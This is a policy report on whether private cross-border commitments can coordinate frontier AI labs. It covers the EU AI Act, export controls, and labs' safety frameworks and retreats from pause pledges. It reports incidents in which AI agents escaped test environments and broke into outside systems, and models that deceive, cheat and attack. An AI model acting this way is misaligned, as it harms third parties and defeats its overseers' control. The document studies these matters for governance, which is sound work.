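# Can private cross-border commitments coordinate AI companies where national law cannot?

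## What is a private cross-border rule, and why consider one for AI?

A private rule is made and enforced by a body other than a state, such as a union, a profession or a group of companies. Some private rules apply in many countries. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters, has one called Global Rule One. The union's *What is Global Rule One?* says that members may not work without a union contract anywhere in the world, in any line of work where the union has a national agreement. Fellow members handle discipline, and they can fine, suspend or expel an actor for a job abroad even if the job was legal there.

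AI companies have also made promises that apply wherever they operate. In May 2024 leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it examines. The commitments provide for no fine or tribunal, so a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) that breaks its word may face no penalty unless a law requires the same thing.

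Could AI companies bind one another across borders as tightly as the actors do? They may not need to if national law already reaches far enough, and in 2026 it began to reach quite far.

### The main terms

Scholars call private rules of this sort transnational private regulation. The legal scholar van Thiel (2025), in *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*, follows the sociologist Tim Bartley in explaining each word of the term. "Transnational" means that the rules cross national borders. "Private" means that the rule makers are formally independent of government, though they include parties outside the industry. "Regulation" means that the makers try to enforce compliance rather than only state values. A pact that AI labs alone wrote and enforced would be self-regulation, which Bartley's definition excludes but the broader term "private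 rule" includes.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law required its maker to give. Once made, it may be enforceable, but often it is not. In 2005, workers at factories in five countries that supplied Wal-Mart sued the retailer in the United States, arguing among other things that it had failed to enforce its own code of conduct for suppliers. They lost, and in van Thiel's account the court feared that liability would discourage American companies from making such voluntary efforts. A judge who reasoned the same way about AI safety would also leave a lab's published framework unenforceable.

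Companies that have not accepted a private rule may gain from the restraint of those that have. For example, if nine clothing brands pay for safer factories, the tenth can undercut them. Courts occasionally narrow the gap between signatories and outsiders. In a climate case against Shell, the Hague District Court held in 2021 that the United Nations' non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights helped to define the care that Dutch law expects of a company, whether or not the company had endorsed them. Van Thiel reports that the appeal court rejected the claims against Shell in November 2024 but kept that interpretation of the law.

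Three kinds of private rule have long been used across borders. Union rules bind a union's members, who discipline one another and can refuse work together. Framework agreements set labour standards across a multinational company's operations. The company makes them with a global union federation, an international body of national unions in one sector. Professional codes set duties for everyone in an occupation, such as medicine or engineering, and often let the profession's own bodies punish breaches.

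### Why national law has trouble with frontier AI

Private labour rules multiplied from the 1990s because states had failed to agree on binding rules for multinationals, and courts in rich countries seldom held a parent company liable for what its subsidiaries or suppliers did abroad. Two US Supreme Court decisions, in 2013 and 2018, later closed off most such claims in the United States. Claimants had brought around 40 cases in the European Union by 2017, and van Thiel calls the record there long and not very successful.

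The gap in AI differs from the one in clothing, where brands bought from countries whose governments could not or would not enforce labour standards. The governments that host frontier labs are among the most powerful in the world, and little would stop them from inspecting a lab if they chose to. The difficulty is that most governments have millions of users to protect but no lab in their own country to regulate. CSIS points out that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to work at the frontier. Those firms are in a few countries, while people use their models over the internet almost everywhere.

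A government that does host a lab can restrain it, but the drawbacks are immediate and the benefit depends on what labs elsewhere do. Customers can switch to a foreign model, and researchers and investment may follow them. The dangerous work then continues in another country, perhaps with less care. This argument rests on incentives, and evidence of frontier research moving abroad to escape a safety law is hard to find. Even so, the fear of losing business and research to other countries shapes policy. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has focused on winning the global AI race, particularly against China, and treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle.

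### Where national law does cross borders

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A Californian lab must comply or give up its European customers. The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) if they took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train or if the European Commission's AI Office designates them individually. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted about eighteen models above the training threshold in May 2026.

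The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can first demand documents. If those do not suffice, it can evaluate a model itself or send in independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. Finally, under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can request that a company fix the problem or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* (European Commission) sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

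The Act also gives some voluntary commitments the force of law. A company under scrutiny can offer to take particular steps against a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they will meet their duties, has a weaker legal effect. Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while developers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. Christoph named Meta in May 2026 as the most prominent non-signatory. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the code into account.

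Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have become the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model under test broke into the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. None had opened by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)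 quoted a Commission spokesperson saying that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt at the outset. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but the lawyers in Constantin's article thought the exemption covered testing. If the lawyers are right, a law that works through market access has little power over a lab until the lab has a product to sell.

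Staffing also limits the AI Office. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people working on general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Export controls also reach across borders, by limiting what leaves a country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it announced the same day that it was switching off both models for all customers worldwide. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and DW reported the end of the controls about three weeks after the original order.

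A single letter to one company had therefore changed what people could use on every continent, but its legal basis was less solid. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department appeared to be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time; earlier rules had covered a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

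The episode also bears on the worry that restraint merely moves activity elsewhere. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that had apparently alarmed officials. If so, users who lost Fable could get much the same capability from a competitor. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, and the suspension was too short to show whether customers would have left for good. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, which would have reduced OpenAI's advantage from the suspension. The order covered access to two finished models, not what Anthropic could train next.

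### The United States and China

The United States, home to most of the leading labs, has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI safety. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois has approved a bill that also requires outside evaluation. The Trump administration opposes such state laws and set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge them. Its own safety measures have been mostly voluntary. They include a June 2026 order under which companies may give officials early access to new models, and the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. Congress might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The draft joined dozens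 of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible.

China regulates AI largely when companies offer it to the public. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 made companies that offer generative AI to people in mainland China responsible for its content, and required some of them to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. The measures did not cover research and development that a company had not opened to the Chinese public, and lawyers see the same gap in the EU's Act. Chinese labs also publish the weights of many models. A foreign regulator can order a lab to stop distributing such a model, but it cannot recall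 the copies that users have already downloaded.

### Four tests for a private rule

National law is strongest over models that a company wants to sell or export, and weakest over training and testing inside the lab. That is the best reason to consider a private rule for AI. The labs decide what they train and who may observe it, so they could agree on things that a market regulator struggles to control. They might also want to do so. One motive that van Thiel takes from Bartley is the wish for a collective benefit that no company could secure alone, and a slower, more careful race would be such a benefit. But van Thiel also warns that firms that join a voluntary scheme may have little interest in complying with it.

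Four tests therefore apply to any such rule: reach (whom it binds), detection (how a breach is discovered), sanction (what penalty follows a breach), and exit (how easily a party can leave or rewrite the rule).

The actors' union's Global Rule One applies to members anywhere in the world, but not to a local actor who takes the part instead. The Seoul commitments have much the same problem, since they do not bind a lab that never signed them. The twenty signatories are a large share of an industry with so few firms at the frontier, but one capable outsider could affect the result far more than one non-union actor affects a union.

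Violations are much easier to detect in film than in AI. A film shows who acted in it, so the film itself is often evidence that an actor broke the rule. The public can't see when a lab skips a safety test, so outsiders have to rely on inspections or whistleblowers. CSIS found that, of its nine frameworks, only the Seoul commitments and New York's law did not mention whistleblower protection. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations.

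An actor caught breaking the rule faces penalties ranging from a reprimand to expulsion, while a lab faces only criticism. Criticism can still influence companies. Van Thiel notes that many multinationals accepted private labour rules after public campaigns, even though the campaigns had not hurt their share prices or sales, because they valued approval. But those campaigns got companies to sign the rules, which is easier than complying with them.

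Both actors and AI labs can escape their commitments, but actors give up more to do so. An actor who wants to avoid the union's discipline has to give up full membership. A lab can loosen its own safety framework and remain a signatory, because the Seoul commitments let each company set the thresholds at which it would act. A lab can avoid even the EU's AI Act by keeping a model off the European market, but it then loses the revenue from that market for as long as it stays away.

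## What did AI companies promise from 2023 to mid-2026, and did they keep it?

Between July 2023 and mid-2026, AI companies made safety promises to the White House, to the governments at the Seoul summit and, in frameworks they wrote themselves, to the public. They kept many of the easier ones. They disclosed little about how they protect their models from theft, and by 2026 the leading labs had loosened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

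### Promises to governments

Seven companies made the first commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen made the same eight commitments. They agreed to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

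The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it let a company slightly behind the leaders release a new model without doing any of this. The September text closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The document was three pages long. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it neither defined satisfactory conduct nor made anyone responsible for checking compliance.

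Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and a few more joined later. The original group was more international than the White House one. It included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The central promise was also easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework.

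Some signatories failed even that test. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. It produced a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on work by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published a framework two years after Seoul.

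The White House commitments also included creating or joining a forum for sharing safety standards and information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, that same July, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum can apparently decide who joins and limit what members do with the information they share. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing risk information through a forum only if it had such restrictions, and most of the companies that earned credit used the Frontier Model Forum.

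The Forum has no known power to make a member test, delay or withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, treats the Forum as a source of feedback to use "where appropriate", alongside academics and the US government.

### The labs' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the promise that gave the policy its force, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

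OpenAI's version sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

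OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject them, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore work for the company that wants to sell it.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with a quotation from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company stored weights in a secure environment, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it.

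That gave 480 scores, one for each company on each indicator. The team used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two authors scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, it is hard to say exactly what a company must do to "protect children".

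Wang and colleagues give an average score of 52% in the conference abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The detailed table in the full paper differs slightly from the text, and its scores average about 53%, but OpenAI and Apple are still first and last.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 42.5% for those that signed in September (about 45% on the figures in the table). Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring, so the extra two months probably explain little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It was the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37%, below the September average. Forum members also tended to score high, but they were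 already among the largest and best-resourced developers, so the Forum may have had nothing to do with their scores.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights. The average is 17% in the text, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. It is 23% in the table, because Palantir has full marks there and zero in the text. On either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it, although someone who stole the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards.

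Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but those that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. The seven that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to show that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list.

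These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A lab that guards its weights carefully may have good reason not to describe how, so its zero may be unfair. Other scores may be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show how much companies did because of the promise, since many would have tested their models anyway. The 52% is best read as the share of promised actions for which the public could find evidence.

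### The record by the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its latest index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against each other, but could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

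| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes |
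| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

A company could get a low grade without breaking a promise, because the experts also judged things that few companies had promised, such as a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people. The grades also can't show a decline since Wang and colleagues' study, which used different questions and covered a different set of companies.

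In 2023 the companies told the White House that they would draw on independent experts to red-team all major public releases. Three years later, the reviewers found that almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by someone truly independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company before outside testing was complete. That did not break the 2023 promise, which covered only public releases, but a model can do harm before its release, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed.

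The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The index has limits. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and it did not grade how well they protect model weights because they disclose so little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not the missing framework. The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare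 the old and new versions of the companies' texts.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with two lists. The first is of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others. The second is of recommendations for the whole industry to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

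Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams, but only in conditions that depend on its competitors. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is when the temptation to carry on is greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

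Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one lab stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. A study by the research organisation RAND had concluded that the strictest standard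 for protecting weights was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, a strict promise gives a company a motive to misread its own tests, and outsiders would find a biased reading harder to spot than an open change of policy.

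One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outside experts review a nearly complete version and comment publicly. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers already pose, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

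In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in the change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This adds little, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, still does not commit the company unilaterally to the industry-wide standards.

The old promise affected what Anthropic did while keeping it was affordable. Anthropic says the promise led it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 it also introduced the stricter safeguards the policy required, at what it called a reasonable cost. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive.

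### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI made its own standards partly dependent on competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

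OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond as more labs produced frontier models. The reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help from another. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the clause.

The duty to announce an adjustment does constrain OpenAI, which cannot invoke the exception without saying so publicly. But OpenAI itself decides whether the other conditions hold. If several labs adopt similar exceptions, one careless release by an outsider could give all of them grounds to lower their standards at once. The index's reviewers feared a collective race to the bottom for much the same reason.

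OpenAI has also been accused of breaking the framework without invoking the exception. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. The critics have the better reading, because the framework's list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for any High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use, whether or not it can act independently in this way. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the framework mentions such independence when it describes the risk. Nobody had the authority to settle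 the dispute before the model came out.

OpenAI did slow down as it approached its next threshold. In August 2026 it decided that Astra, a forthcoming system, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of its training and research. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching the framework's thresholds. The written limit probably influenced the decision to pause, but OpenAI began revising it as soon as it held up the company's work.

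### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI had written an unusually precise rule. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

xAI's explanation was that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. It is true that a programmer may care less about a coding model's honesty in conversation than about whether the code works. But xAI had adopted the threshold to limit the risk of losing control of its models, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater, if anything, in a model that carries out tasks by itself. An exemption for coding models would also have been more convincing if xAI had announced it before it needed one. The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

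The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about xAI's framework as a whole. It found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so it judged the thresholds non-binding in effect. Anthropic changed its rule openly and OpenAI wrote its exception in advance, while xAI left its rule unchanged and released the model despite it.

### Reach, detection, sanction and exit

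The commitments covered most of the leading Western labs, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories of either set. Because each Seoul signatory wrote its own framework, Anthropic's promise to pause bound only Anthropic. Gallagher thinks the promise failed for that reason. A shared rule with the same content might have survived longer, because a company that kept it would not have fallen behind other signatories.

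Outsiders found breaches most easily where a rule contained a number or required a document. They could compare xAI's score with its limit, and could see that Mistral had no framework. Vaguer rules led to arguments. Google, for example, had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro, then mentioned additional tests of its own. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

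Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. Such reports are useful, but these lapses were minor and easy to admit. Anthropic's current policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. The policy has also replaced lists of required safeguards with a duty to make a strong argument for safety, which suits a fast-changing field but gives a reviewer less to check.

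Companies that broke their promises received criticism and poor grades, but neither took a model off the market. A company that kept an expensive promise could lose customers and investors to one that did not. Some state laws now penalise a developer for departing from its published framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) stated that its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance document significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, so the strongest promises may remain the hardest to enforce.

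Companies could also easily withdraw from their commitments. Anthropic can change its policy if its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. It must publish the new text and record what changed, but it does not need consent from other labs, governments or the public. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, most with only minor changes.

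In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that it would probably be best for outside bodies, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough. National regulation could do this if countries harmonised their rules. Anthropic suggested that, in the shorter run, independent auditors or standards bodies might hold labs to a common voluntary standard.

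## What happened when the leading labs tried to slow down in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs agreed publicly that AI development should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training, and six companies signed a page of safety promises at the White House. But the labs did not promise one another to slow down together, so each still has to decide alone how far behind it can risk falling.

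### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that the labs might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They wanted the option of pacing, or deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Nobody yet had the technical and governance tools to do this across the whole frontier, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

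The signatories included many research leaders, such as chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI, and several founders of Anthropic. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, explaining that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Schulman and the others who added comments wrote in a personal capacity, and an employee's signature does not bind the employer.

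### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the July statement, and on 12 September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

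Amodei had seen little point in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers had plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on preventing misalignment.

Pacing in this sense does not mean that training stops. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

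1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside safety assessors would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. They would check that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
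3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Only the step on embedded evaluators was binding, and only on Anthropic. Amodei committed the company to it whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require those rivals to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

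Coordination among democracies was harder. Amodei conceded that some useful forms would raise legal difficulties and need government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is plainly true of steps OpenAI takes alone, but less clearly true of an agreement with Anthropic to train more slowly.

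For the global step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

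### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed working through.

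The main problem was that none of the three endorsements that day set a date or speed, or named a model the company would hold back. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was a real change of plan, but OpenAI could postpone going public without slowing its training.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted regulation that favoured them. Whether or not he was right about their motives, his test was fair, because a lab that believes it should slow down can start with its own models.

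### The lead over China

Amodei argued that labs in democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed down would then overtake them and create a serious risk to national security. If the lead were nine months, American labs could delay by a total of nine months, whether all at once or a few weeks at a time.

American labs have fairly little time to slow down before Chinese labs catch up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month one. A lab that slows down alone has even less time, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.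 It might lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese lab caught up. Coordination would let each lab slow down more than it could alone.

The calculation assumes that Chinese labs maintain their pace. If they rely partly on copying American advances, a slower American frontier would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the delay. But a Chinese lab that stole an American model's weights could close the gap almost at once. Governments can also try to lengthen the lead, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed and often critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this part of the argument and adds that the present lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

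People who disagree about the limit mostly disagree about which danger is worse. If Chinese leadership in AI would be a catastrophe, American labs should never give up their whole lead. But if a badly controlled model could be a catastrophe no matter who built it, it might be worth falling behind to avoid building one first.

Cooperation with China could remove the limit altogether, but it made little progress. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline may help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

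### The White House Accord

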